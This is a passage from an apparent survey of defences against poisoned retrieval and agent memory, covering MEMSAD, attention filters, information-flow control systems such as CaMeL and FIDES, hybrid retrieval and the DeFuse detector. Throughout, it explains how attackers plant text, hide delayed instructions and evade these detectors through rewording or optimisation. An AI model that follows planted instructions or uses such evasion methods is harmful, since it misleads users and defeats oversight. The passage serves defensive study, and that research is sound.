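A defender could also check what the system produces. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) examined the output of three open systems that search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. They simulated an attacker who adds about 13 words to a publicly editable page, such as a discussion thread, to promote a product or business that doesn't exist. When the search returned the altered text, between 38 and 51 per cent of the reports mentioned the invented product or business. For example, a report on Mexican food in Austin recommended a fictitious restaurant alongside real ones.

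For each successful attack, cosine similarity was measured between the poisoned report and a clean report on the same question. As a baseline, clean reports on the same topic were compared with one another.

| System | Poisoned report and its clean version | Clean reports on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

The poisoned reports were more similar to their clean versions than clean reports on one topic were to each other. A second measure, which compares the texts token by token, gave the same ordering with smaller gaps. A threshold loose enough to accept the normal variety of reports on a topic would therefore accept most of the poisoned ones. This is probably because the attack changes only a sentence or two, so the rest of the report dominates its embedding, as the legitimate sentences did on the 20-sentence page.

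The comparison is uneven, however, because each poisoned report answers the same question as its clean version, while the clean reports in the baseline answer different questions, which can involve different cities or products. This must account for some of the gap in similarity. Pairs of clean reports on the same question would make a fairer baseline, since these systems search and write differently each time. If such pairs had a similarity of 0.95, for example, the poisoned reports would stand out.

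Even with a better baseline, the defender would have no clean report to compare with, just as they would lack the clean emails that ZEDD uses. Running the system again wouldn't reliably produce a clean report, since the second search could return the same altered page.

Checking the retrieved text for odd wording did not help either. The snippets with planted text were slightly more fluent than ordinary posts, and low perplexity predicted poisoning with an AUROC of 0.675. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore tend to discard real people's posts and keep the advertisement.

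## Can a score make evasion costly for the attacker?

An attacker can evade distance and topic scores by writing text that stays close to legitimate text, because the attack doesn't depend on being far from it. A defender can instead score something the attack does depend on. Planted text can do harm only if the system retrieves it, so it must lie close to the questions the attacker wants to influence. It must also change the answer, which may leave a trace inside the language model. If a detector measures one of these properties, an attacker who lowers the score may also weaken the attack.

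### Flagging text that matches past questions too well

Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, applies this idea to the memory of an AI agent. MEMSAD checks each new entry before the agent saves it. Nobody knows at that point which question will retrieve the entry, so the detector compares it with a history of recent questions *q*₁ to *q*ₘ. The score of an entry *c* is

s(*c*) = max cos(*E*(*c*), *E*(*q*ⱼ)),

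where *E* is the encoder and the maximum is over all the questions in the history. A high score means that the entry closely matches at least one past question. The defender scores a sample of legitimate entries in the same way and calculates their mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. MEMSAD rejects a new entry if

s(*c*) > *μ* + *κσ*,

with *κ* = 2 in the main tests.

Suppose the staff assistant's legitimate entries have a mean score of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the threshold is 0.45 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.61. A planted entry about the expenses portal has a similarity of 0.78 to the question "How do I claim a train fare?", and MEMSAD rejects it. It also rejects a useful help page that answers the same question, which scores 0.66. Good help pages are similar to the questions people ask, so MEMSAD is likely to wrongly reject some of the most useful ones.

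Gowda's deployed version averages s(*c*) with the entry's mean similarity to all the questions in the history. This is meant to catch both entries that match one question closely and entries that match many questions moderately well.

### Why a lower score means worse retrieval

Let *e* be the entry's embedding and *q*\* the embedding of the closest past question, both scaled to length 1. Their cosine similarity is then the product *e* · *q*\*, which is also the number a retrieval system uses to rank the entry for that question. The direction in which this number rises fastest is

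∇s = *q*\* − (*e* · *q*\*)*e*.

The detector and the retrieval system use the same number, so they share this gradient. A small step that lowers the score by 0.01 also lowers the entry's similarity to the question by 0.01. Gowda calls this gradient coupling. It also holds for any smooth score that always rises with retrieval similarity, although the two numbers may then fall by different amounts.

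Gowda also proves a converse. If a score does not always rise with retrieval similarity, some embedding has a higher similarity but a lower score than another. An attacker who could move an embedding freely could then raise its similarity while lowering its score. Distance from the average of a collection has this weakness.

The theorem requires an encoder whose embeddings have a fixed length, and it covers only continuous changes to an embedding. It also applies to a real attack only if the target question is in the history. If nobody has asked about a benefit that starts next month, a planted entry could match a future question about it almost perfectly and still get a low score.

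Even when the question is in the history, evading MEMSAD may not weaken the attack much. Retrieval depends on rank, so an entry that loses similarity keeps its place unless other entries overtake it. MEMSAD also limits the similarity of the legitimate entries that compete with the planted one. If every entry in the assistant's memory has passed the same check, none has a similarity above 0.61 to any question in the history, and a planted entry at 0.60 would rank at or near the top.

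Gowda also gives a condition that is supposed to guarantee detection. MEMSAD should catch the planted entry if its similarity to the target question exceeds that of the closest legitimate entry in the reference sample by more than *κσ* plus an allowance for calibration error. In the example, *κσ* is 0.16 and Gowda's allowance for a sample of 50 entries is 0.044, so the difference must exceed 0.204.

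The proof assumes that the closest legitimate entry scores about as high as the threshold. This assumption can fail for a question on a rare subject, such as parking permits. If the closest legitimate entry has a similarity of 0.30 and the planted one 0.55, the gap is 0.25, which satisfies the condition. But 0.55 is below the threshold of 0.61, so MEMSAD accepts the planted entry.

The deployed score has a weaker link to retrieval, as Gowda acknowledges, because half of it depends on questions the attacker doesn't care about. A change that moves an entry slightly closer to the target question and much further from all the others can lower the combined score while improving retrieval. Gowda argues that lowering the combined score still lowers retrieval similarity as long as the gradients of its two halves don't point in strongly opposed directions, but that condition isn't sufficient to rule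 out such a change.

### What MEMSAD caught

Gowda tested MEMSAD on a memory of 1,000 synthetic entries, such as reminders, calendar events and user preferences, and calibrated it on 50 legitimate entries. The agent retrieved five entries for each question. The table covers three published attacks under ordinary calibration. Its third column gives the share of target questions for which the agent retrieved at least one planted entry with no defence.

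| Attack | What the attacker can do | Questions affected | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Write to memory and add a trigger phrase to questions | 100% | 0.00 | 0.870 |
| MINJA | Send messages that the agent saves | 14% | 0.40 | 0.914 |
| InjecMEM | Interact with the agent once | 7% | 0.20 | 0.816 |

The detection rates are based on only 5 planted entries for AgentPoison, 10 for MINJA and 15 for InjecMEM. AgentPoison is another case where a detector had a respectable AUROC but caught nothing at its threshold.

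When the calibration questions included AgentPoison's trigger phrase, the detection rate rose to 1.00, but a defender would not normally know the phrase. An attacker can also plant the entry before anyone uses the trigger, so the history would contain no question like it when MEMSAD checks the entry.

MEMSAD raised no false alarms in the main test, but that result depends on the questions used for calibration. In a separate test, it flagged 9.0 and 13.8 per cent of legitimate entries in two conditions where the calibration questions came from the right subject area. It flagged 37.0 per cent when half of the questions came from that area, and more than 95 per cent when the questions were random or unrelated. Legitimate entries have little in common with unrelated questions, so calibrating on those questions sets the threshold too low. The problem does not show in the AUROC for MINJA, which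 was 0.914 throughout.

Closeness to questions ranked planted entries better than the outlier scores did. On the same three attacks, the Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.420, 0.694 and 0.452, and a nearest-neighbour score had 0.533, 0.786 and 0.534. MEMSAD had 1.000, 0.914 and 0.816. Calibration for all the methods included AgentPoison's trigger.

The planted entries may have been easy to recognise by reading them. GPT-4o-mini judged 20 planted entries per attack and 50 legitimate ones without error. It took about 1.2 seconds per entry, roughly 1,000 times as long as MEMSAD. Gowda attributes the model's success to command-like wording in the planted text, such as requests to override safety checks. The tests therefore provide little evidence about detecting an ordinary false sentence like the one about the expenses portal.

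A detector that misses some planted entries may barely slow an attack. Gowda simulated 20 agents that shared one memory and sometimes saved what they had retrieved. With *κ* = 2, planted text reached every agent as quickly as it did with no defence. With *κ* = 1, it did not spread, but that setting flagged 10 per cent of legitimate entries in another test.

### Changes of wording

Word substitution let 80 to 100 per cent of planted entries evade the score with no loss of retrieval. The coupling theorem doesn't rule this out, because a gradient describes the effect of moving an embedding a tiny step in a chosen direction. An attacker can only change the text, and each change makes the embedding jump to another point. Many encoders give paraphrases almost identical embeddings, so the jump can be too small to affect an entry's rank but large enough to take its score below the threshold.

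It is unclear how much of the evasion the substitution caused. It lowered similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, which could take an entry to 0.60 from 0.62 but not from 0.78. Under ordinary calibration, MEMSAD had also missed all of the AgentPoison entries and most of the others before the substitution. In another of Gowda's tests, where the calibration included the trigger, MEMSAD still caught all of the AgentPoison entries and 80 per cent of the MINJA entries after substitution.

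Gowda added a check on the frequency of letter sequences, which changes when an attacker swaps in synonyms. This raised the detection rate for reworded InjecMEM entries from 0.00 to 0.40.

### The perfect combined result

Gowda reports that a combination of defences achieved a detection rate of 1.00 and a false-positive rate of 0.00 on all three attacks. One of the defences is a watermark, a statistical pattern that the system adds to the wording of every legitimate entry it writes. The system rejects any entry without the pattern.

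The watermark had the same perfect scores when Gowda tested it alone, so the combined result is no evidence that MEMSAD contributed anything. Watermarking requires the defender to control everything that goes into memory, and Gowda warns that it fails silently when an agent saves conversations automatically. The combined false-positive rate is also hard to explain, because the system rejects an entry if any of its detectors flags it, and one detector alone flagged 1 per cent of legitimate entries.

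A check on a single new entry cannot easily catch harm that appears only later. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) contains 1,227 test cases in which someone poisons an agent's memory. Some use one entry that is openly harmful by itself. Others use several entries that look plausible separately and mislead the agent only when it retrieves them together, or an entry that has no effect until a particular task comes up. Checking entries for consistency before saving them worked much better against the first kind than against the others. The paper did not test MEMSAD, which might catch one of these less obvious entries if it closely matches a past question. But an attacker who spreads a claim over several entries may not need any of them to match unusually closely.

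### Text that is retrieved too often

An attacker who wants to affect many questions has to get planted text into many sets of search results, and a defender can count how often each document appears. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) looks for "hubs", documents that appear unusually often, and reports that they turn up for 20 to 50 per cent of queries or more, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for normal documents. A planted page that appeared less often would be harder to spot but would reach fewer people. Counting appearances doesn't help against an attacker who only wants to change the answer about train fares, because a page that appears for one kind of question isn't a hub.

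Defenders sometimes assume without testing that this kind of link between evasion and a weaker attack protects them. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a system that traces a wrong answer back to the poisoned text behind it. The paper tests it against attackers who know how it works, but these attackers don't target one of the system's signals, on the grounds that weakening that signal would also weaken the attack. This is plausible, but an attacker may be able to weaken a signal enough to escape detection and still have a working attack.

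### Stealth as a guessing game

*Through the Stealth Lens* starts from the other thing an attack needs, which is influence over the answer. If one planted passage among ten makes the model give a wrong answer, that passage must have outweighed the other nine. The paper argues that this makes the attack easier to detect, and defines stealth by means of a game:

1. A referee picks a question and retrieves the passages for it from a clean store.
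2. The attacker adds planted passages to the store, up to a fixed share of the results, and the referee retrieves again.
3. The referee gives the defender the question and both sets of passages in random order.
4. The defender guesses which set contains the planted text.

The defender's advantage is

|P(correct guess) − ½|.

An attack is *τ*-stealthy if no defender with a practical amount of computing time has an advantage greater than *τ*. If *τ* = 0, the attack is perfectly stealthy, and no such defender can do better than guessing at random.

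This definition is demanding because it covers every possible defender, not just existing detectors. A single successful defender shows that an attack is not stealthy, but tests can't prove that an attack is stealthy, because an untested defender might still succeed. The paper's own defender guessed correctly 78 per cent of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. Its success rate varied from 41 to 99 per cent across models, question sets, attacks and settings. The researchers counted only attacks that had already worked on an undefended system.

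The game is also easier than a defender's real task, because a deployed system, like ZEDD, has no clean version to compare with.

### The attention filter

The filter in *Through the Stealth Lens* works on a single set of passages. It uses attention weights, the numbers in a language model that control how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one. The filter averages these weights over all layers, then adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each passage. It can count all of a passage's tokens or only the 5 or 10 that receive the most attention, so that long passages don't get high totals just because of their length. It then converts the totals into percentage shares.

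With ten passages, an even split gives each one 10 per cent. The filter calculates the variance of the shares and, if it exceeds 26.2, removes the passage with the largest share. If one passage has a share of *p* per cent and the other nine split the rest equally, then

variance = (*p* − 10)² / 9.

The filter keeps a passage with 22 per cent of the attention, which gives a variance of 16, and removes one with 28 per cent, which gives a variance of 36. The cut-off is about 25 per cent, or two and a half times an equal share. The filter repeats this until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted. In the main tests, that limit was one passage in ten, the same number the researchers planted.

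The researchers set the threshold at 26.2, one standard deviation above the mean variance in clean results for one set of questions. This low threshold helps to explain the false-positive rate of 0.24 mentioned earlier. The filter could remove at most one passage in ten, so 0.24 must be the share of clean result sets that lost a passage. The share of clean passages removed would be about 0.024.

The table shows attack success on RealtimeQA, the set of news questions, with one planted passage among ten and the filter counting all tokens.

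| Model | Instruction, no filter | Instruction, filter | False passage, no filter | False passage, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 88.2% | 5.0% | 17.2% | 6.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 26.6% | 2.4% | 23.4% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 2.8% | 29.4% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 49.6% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 33.4% | 7.0% | 26.6% | 9.2% |

GPT-4o's attention weights are not public, so the researchers computed the shares with Mistral-7B. The filter still worked, which means a defender can use it with a closed model. But an attacker can also run Mistral-7B and check a planted passage against the same filter.

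The number of tokens counted can matter a lot. With passages from Wikipedia and questions from Natural Questions, planted instructions succeeded against Llama 2 in 45.6 per cent of cases when the filter counted all tokens, but in only 6.4 per cent when it counted the top five. The best number varied with the model and the attack, and a defender would not know the attack in advance.

The false passages may have been easier to catch because the researchers put each false text into its passage twice. Kumar and Sahaym list this evaluation among those with a repetition cue for that reason. The resulting passages were about 390 characters long, compared with about 190 for a legitimate passage. Repetition and length could both raise a passage's total attention when the filter counts every token. They don't explain the results for planted instructions, which were no longer than ordinary passages.

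### Attackers who hide their influence

The researchers also optimised planted passages to produce the wrong answer while keeping attention evenly spread. These passages succeeded in 10 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the model and question set, averaging 22 per cent. Each test used only 20 questions, so the highest figure is 7 successes, and the true rate for that test could plausibly be from 15 to 59 per cent. The tests also favoured questions on which the original attack had worked, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

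Optimising one passage to evade detection took an average of 1.7 to 5.2 hours, depending on the test, which is about 1,000 times as long as writing an ordinary poisoned passage. If the hardware cost $3 an hour, the slowest case would cost about $16 per question. That would discourage someone who wanted to poison thousands of answers, but not someone who cared about one valuable answer. Access may be a bigger obstacle, because the attacker had to know the exact question, the legitimate passages retrieved with it and the model's internal workings.

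*AttnTrace* (2025) reports a similar result for a different attention-based method, which identifies the text responsible for an answer. Text that changed the answer but drew little attention was hard to produce, even when using only one layer of the model made the attacker's job easier. However, *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes filters of this kind as fragile against attackers who optimise their text to avoid detection.

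*Through the Stealth Lens* argues that the trade-off between stealth and effectiveness is fundamental, but it has no theorem linking influence to attention. It states that attention weights are only a proxy for influence and do not measure what caused an answer. An attack must influence the answer to work, but a new kind of attack might do so without producing unusual attention weights.

### Closeness and influence compared

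MEMSAD's argument is more exact because its basic score is the same number that retrieval uses. But legitimate pages also have to be close to questions, and a planted page only has to be about as close as they are. The attention filter's score is linked more loosely to what the attack requires, but that requirement is more unusual. A legitimate passage rarely has to overrule nine others, although a genuine update may have to.

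Both methods can penalise a page for being useful. If only one passage answers a question, the model will probably give it most of its attention, and the filter may remove it. *Through the Stealth Lens* therefore assumes that at least two legitimate passages support the right answer and that all the legitimate passages agree. The company's single page about parking permits doesn't meet the first condition, and it could also score too high on MEMSAD if people often ask about permits.

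The attention filter requires planted passages to be a minority, because several of them can share the attention and keep the variance low. That condition would not hold in the *PoisonedRAG* test described earlier, where nearly all of the top five passages were poisoned. MEMSAD scores each entry separately, so planting more entries doesn't help any one of them pass. However, a single planted passage that is no closer to the question than legitimate ones could pass MEMSAD and still draw enough attention for the filter to remove it.

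The filter also measures attention only from the tokens of the answer, and the claims made for it cover only attacks that change what the answer says. Like the contradiction checks, it could therefore miss a planted line that only asks for an extra action, such as forwarding expense claims. MEMSAD does not depend on what the text does, so it could catch such a line, but only if the entry containing it matched a past question unusually well.

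Neither method makes evasion much harder for an attacker who can edit an existing page. The expenses page already matches questions about train fares, and adding a sentence about a portal would barely change its embedding. If the page passed MEMSAD before the edit, it would probably pass again. The attention filter could still catch the edit if the portal sentence dominated the answer, but it would remove the whole passage, including any correct instructions.

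## What can structural checks catch?

Suppose the company replaces its expenses form, and the finance team adds the sentence "A new portal replaces the old form" to the help page. An attacker with a fake portal could have planted the same sentence a week earlier. A detector that reads only the text must give both versions the same score, because they differ only in who wrote them and why. Kumar and Sahaym exclude this problem from their audit, which doesn't try to detect a fluent falsehood from a legitimate source.

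A structural check is based on where text came from, what role it has or what it may influence. The company could record the author of every edit, require a second person to approve changes, and prevent help pages from triggering payments.

| Record or rule | True update | Outsider's edit | Edit from a stolen finance account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author on record | Finance team | Unrelated account | Finance team |
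| Second person approved it | Yes | No | No |
| Page may trigger a payment | No | No | No |

Checking the author's name catches an edit by the outsider, but not one by the thief who has the finance team's password. Only the approval record distinguishes the thief's edit from the true update, and a busy colleague might have approved the thief's edit too. The payment rule limits the harm, because no version of the page can trigger a payment, but it doesn't identify the false sentence, so the assistant will still send staff to the fake portal.

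### Keeping track of where text came from

A system can also keep a reliability score for each source. One simple formula is (*g* + 1)/(*g* + *b* + 2), where *g* is the number of a source's pages that reviewers found sound and *b* is the number they found false. A finance account with 48 sound pages and no false ones scores 49/50, or 0.98, and anyone who steals the account gets that score too. An honest new employee starts at only 0.5. Kumar and Sahaym added a similar estimate to their scorer but do not count it as a detection result. They also note that such scores can be abused to make honest sources lose trust.

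Provenance, the record of where text came from, is useful only while it stays attached to the text. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted single documents, written as company policy, in a store shared by three agents that produce financial or medical reports. The documents led the agents to include data that real policy forbids, such as customer numbers. Two of four safety classifiers, including one trained to detect memory poisoning, flagged none of the documents or the resulting reports. The other two flagged 20 and 30 per cent of the reports, although the abstract gives zero detections for all four.

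The store kept no record of who had uploaded each document, so in later sessions the agents treated the planted policy like any other. Ahad and colleagues call this trust laundering. It also misled attempts to trace the cause. The researchers tried three automated tracing methods on 64 cases. One attributed every case to the model, and none identified the memory as the cause in more than half.

They then tested FIDES, a defence that labels untrusted data and restricts what that data can influence. Within a session, FIDES blocked 99 of 101 attacks, but its labels last only until the session ends. In 101 of 110 tests, the label was gone when a later session retrieved the document, and the attack succeeded in all 101 of those tests.

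Ahad and colleagues' own defence saves the label "external" with each document at upload. When an agent retrieves an external document, the system deletes phrases that specify which data to include. This blocked 107 of the 110 attacks. The label is a structural check, but the deletion step matches patterns in the text, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker could reword the phrases. On medical records, the defence failed with two of the models even though the labels survived. The vocabulary of earlier reports saved in the same store led those models to infer that they should include patient identifiers.

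Summaries can also make false information look trusted, a problem the paper leaves open. Suppose the staff assistant reads the altered expenses page and saves a note that staff now claim fares through the portal. Because the assistant wrote the note, the system may label it internal and treat the false statement as trusted. To prevent this, the system would have to give the note the least trusted label among its sources.

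Memory systems lose this kind of information even when nobody attacks them. *EdgeMem* (2026) traced 27 wrong answers from existing systems to their causes. Several systems dropped or shifted dates when extracting facts, or lost qualifiers when summarising, and the next stage treated the altered version as true. In one case, a summary omitted the key fact and the system deleted the original, so no later search could recover it. If "from 1 March" disappears from a note about a portal, nobody can check the note against the edit history.

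*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) proposes storing the original wording separately from the claims a model draws from it, with a link from every claim to its evidence. These links also help with cleanup, because the assistant's note about the portal remains even if the company deletes the false sentence from the expenses page. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) compared correcting only the original memory with also repairing everything derived from it. The longer the correction took, the more errors remained after correcting only the original, compared with repairing everything.

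### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

FIDES and a related system, CaMeL, use information-flow control, an older idea from computer security. Every piece of data carries labels, and anything made from several pieces inherits their combined restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the rule as

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

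where *z* is made from *x* and *y*, and ⊔ means the combination of their labels. Trusted combined with untrusted gives untrusted. For confidentiality, a label can list the people allowed to read the data, and the combination keeps only the people on both lists. If Ana and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

The system checks these labels before the agent uses a tool. It allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. It allows the agent to send data if every recipient has permission to read it, or if the decision to send it was trusted.

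*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL divides work between two language models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values for the program to use. An injected instruction can therefore change a value, but it can't add a step to the plan. Each value also carries a record of its sources and permitted readers.

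Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay an approved train fare claim. The program reads the amount from the claim and the bank account from the payroll record, then makes the payment. An instruction on the help page to pay someone else has no effect, because the planning model never reads the page. If the program did take an account number from the page, the number would be labeled untrusted and the payment rule would reject it.

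If the employee only asks how to claim a fare, the quarantined model reads the page and returns "use the new portal". The assistant passes that on without using a tool, so no rule applies. Information-flow control can stop the instruction version of the attack from forwarding expense claims to an outsider, but it does little against a false claim that a person reads and acts on.

### What the restrictions cost

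Kolluri and colleagues cite evidence that systems of this kind complete up to 30 per cent fewer tasks on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated assistants. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI, which enforces a subset of CaMeL's rules. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

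| System | Flow rules | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Off | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL | On | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |
| RANDORI | On, endorsement allowed | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| RANDORI | On, no endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are roughly 20 to 27 points, so small differences in the table mean little. But other tests also show a large drop in completed tasks when the rules are on. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that, with the rules on, its system completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL. Garby and colleagues quote closer figures from that work, with its system completing 8 of 21 tasks and CaMeL 7. With the rules off, its system completed 15.

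Part of RANDORI's advantage comes from endorsement, which means declaring that untrusted data may be treated as trusted for a particular purpose. Some tasks need endorsement, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file. RANDORI's planning model decides what to endorse before it reads anything untrusted.

That kind of task also produced RANDORI's only failures, two successful attacks in 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as it instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control cannot solve this, since the agent would have to judge from the wording that the request was suspicious. Turning endorsement off blocked the attack, but would also block an honest bill. Separating the two models was generally enough to stop the attack without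 the labels in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, because the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use.

Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user for endorsement instead. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve each job. Their agent completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions overall. But an endorsement covers the whole document, so a user who endorses the expenses page because it looks normal also endorses the sentence planted in it.

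Users may at least pay more attention to approval requests if there are fewer of them. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding assistant approve about 93 per cent of permission requests. The paper's system, FLOWSH, applies flow control to an agent's command line and asks for approval only when it can't show that an action is safe. On 17 office tasks, it made 5.8 times fewer requests per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it could not guarantee was safe, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. On a benchmark of command-line work, it made 22.5 times fewer requests but completed 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks. None of 19 attacks succeeded when the system blocked unsafe actions without asking for approval. FLOWSH also saves labels with the files, so they survive into later sessions, unlike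 the labels in Ahad and colleagues' test of FIDES.

Labels that persist make a system less useful, because combining data can only add restrictions. If one untrusted page goes into a weekly summary, the summary becomes untrusted, and so does every report that uses it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. The arrangement of agents and tools strongly affected how much usefulness the system lost, but no arrangement fully prevented the loss. They conclude that such systems also need a way to remove labels safely, and a mistake at that step would let injected text through.

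Other drawbacks depend on the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that agents sometimes need to follow outside documentation, which strict rules forbid. CaMeL's planning model also has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, found that developers had to document every output format in advance to get reasonable results.

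The rules also have to work as intended. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into text, CaMeL treated the result as trusted. They wrote RANDORI in a language that supports computer-checked proofs, and used such proofs to rule out this class of error. The proofs assume that developers label each source correctly, so they don't help if someone marks a poisoned help page as trusted.

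### Making planted text harder to retrieve

A defender can also change how the system searches. *Semantic Chameleon* tested hybrid retrieval, which combines embedding similarity with BM25, a standard keyword score that rewards words shared with the question, especially rare ones. For each question, the system rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and ranks documents by

score = *α* · (embedding score) + (1 − *α*) · (keyword score).

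Suppose *α* is 0.5. A planted document tuned to resemble the question in embedding space might have an embedding score of 0.95 but a keyword score of only 0.10, for a combined score of 0.525. A genuine page with scores of 0.80 and 0.70 has a combined score of 0.75 and ranks above it.

Thornton's attack uses two planted documents that work together, so it succeeds only if the search returns both among its top results. Thornton also counted a stricter success, where the search returns both for the target question but rarely for ordinary questions. The table shows the results on the security forum.

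| Attacker optimises for | Search | Documents searched | Both retrieved | Strict success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Embeddings only | 67,941 | 38% | 6% |
| Embeddings | Hybrid | 67,941 | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings and keywords | Hybrid | 2,000 | 100% | 20–44% |

Thornton reports that attack success fell from 38 per cent to zero under hybrid retrieval, then rose to between 20 and 44 per cent when attackers targeted both scores. The 38 per cent counts retrieval alone, while the 20 to 44 per cent counts strict success. On either measure, attackers who targeted both scores did better against hybrid retrieval than the original attack did against embeddings alone. However, they had an easier collection, with only 2,000 documents competing for the top places. Thornton didn't run the stronger attack against embedding search alone, so the results don't show how much hybrid retrieval reduced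 its success.

The strict success rate for these attackers was 20 per cent at *α* = 0.7, 36 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 0.3. The paper recommends 0.5 or less, although these attackers did better there and 0.7 stopped the simpler attack just as completely. On a 2,000-document sample of Wikipedia, hybrid retrieval still returned both of the simpler attack's documents in all 25 attempts. Those attacks failed the strict test only because the documents also turned up for ordinary questions. Thornton did not measure how hybrid retrieval affected the quality of legitimate search results.

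The defence relies on a mismatch between a text's embedding and its words. Ordinary prose about claiming a train fare has no such mismatch, and a passage that copies the user's question, as the passages in *PoisonedRAG* do, should get a high keyword score. An attacker who edits the existing expenses page gets that page's ranking without extra work.

### Which questions bring up a document

The same paper's query pattern differential (QPD) is the retrieval-pattern score that did best in its comparison of detectors. It compares how often the search returns a document for sensitive questions, such as how to bypass a login, and for ordinary ones:

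QPD = *f*_sensitive / (*f*_sensitive + *f*_ordinary).

A document that the search returns for 90 per cent of sensitive questions and 10 per cent of ordinary ones has a QPD of 0.9. If the two rates are equal, the QPD is 0.5. A document planted to appear only for questions on one sensitive subject should score close to 1.

The score doesn't depend on the wording of the document, which may be why it held up better than the others on the security forum. But if the company counts questions about changing bank details as sensitive, its one genuine page on the subject will also score near 1. The defender also has to decide in advance which questions are sensitive, and few people would include questions about train fares.

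An attacker can lower a document's QPD by making it appear for ordinary questions too. In the hybrid tests, the documents that targeted both scores appeared for 39 to 54 per cent of ordinary questions on average. If they appeared for every sensitive question, their QPD would be between 0.65 and 0.72.

Ahad and colleagues look for the opposite pattern. They flag documents that the search returns for unusually dissimilar questions, because their planted policies had to influence three agents that ask very different questions. This separated planted from legitimate documents perfectly (AUROC of 1). But the store contained only 90 legitimate documents, and none of them came up for more than one of the three kinds of question. A real company's general policies might well come up for more than one. They also acknowledge that an attacker could plant several narrow documents, one for each agent.

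Neither pattern would reveal the edit to the expenses page, which comes up for the same questions as before.

### Recognising a delayed instruction

Another approach is to look for the grammatical form of an instruction, whatever its topic. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, studied planted instructions that take effect only when a condition is met, such as the user saying "thanks". They gave seven models the same malicious goals as immediate commands and as delayed ones. On average, the models carried out 2.4 per cent of the immediate commands and 16.5 per cent of the delayed ones. Grok-4.20 carried out none of the immediate commands and 34.2 per cent of the delayed ones.

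The delay also worked at times against a model trained to ignore commands in retrieved data. The model followed none of the immediate commands but carried out 11.8 per cent of the delayed ones, always after the condition was met. The researchers explain that the planted text was by then part of the conversation history, which the model treats as more trustworthy than newly retrieved data.

The DeFuse detector scans each document before the model reads it. It scores overlapping 15-word windows, each starting five words after the last, and uses the highest score as the document's score. The windows are short so that the rest of the document doesn't dilute the signal. To score them, DeFuse uses simple word-based embeddings and a linear classifier trained on ordinary emails and generated examples of delayed instructions.

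With no defence, 34.3 per cent of delayed instructions led a simulated assistant running Llama 3.3 70B to make the harmful tool call. DeFuse cut this to 3.0 per cent when set to allow 5 per cent false positives, but only to 25.8 per cent when set to allow 0.1 per cent. It could not be set to the researchers' usual target of 1 per cent false positives because it gave 4.5 per cent of harmless tool outputs almost the maximum score. Two existing classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard, cut attack success to 7.5 and 8.1 per cent at about that target after the researchers retrained them on delayed instructions. These results are not directly comparable with DeFuse's 3.0 per cent, which came with a higher false positive rate.

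Long documents cause false alarms much more often because each extra window can trigger one. A threshold set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary emails flagged 46.0 per cent of full-length Wikipedia articles and 83.9 per cent of government reports. The researchers recommend adjusting the threshold for length.

DeFuse looks for a structure, but it is still a trained text classifier and shares the weaknesses of others. It caught 88.0 per cent of delayed instructions built from phrases it had not seen in training, with 4.7 per cent false positives. Nobody has tested it against an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid detection. Help pages could be difficult even without an attacker, because they are full of harmless conditions such as "When you return from a trip, attach your receipts." The tests used emails, web pages, encyclopedia articles and government reports, but no set of help pages.

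Flow control would label everything the model decides after an untrusted document enters the conversation as untrusted, including a tool call made after the user says "thanks", so it would not have to recognise the condition. Szczepaniak and colleagues did not test such a system. The label would also have to last as long as the instruction does. If the assistant saves the instruction to memory without its label, it will treat the instruction as trusted in the next session.

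## What do checks over time add?

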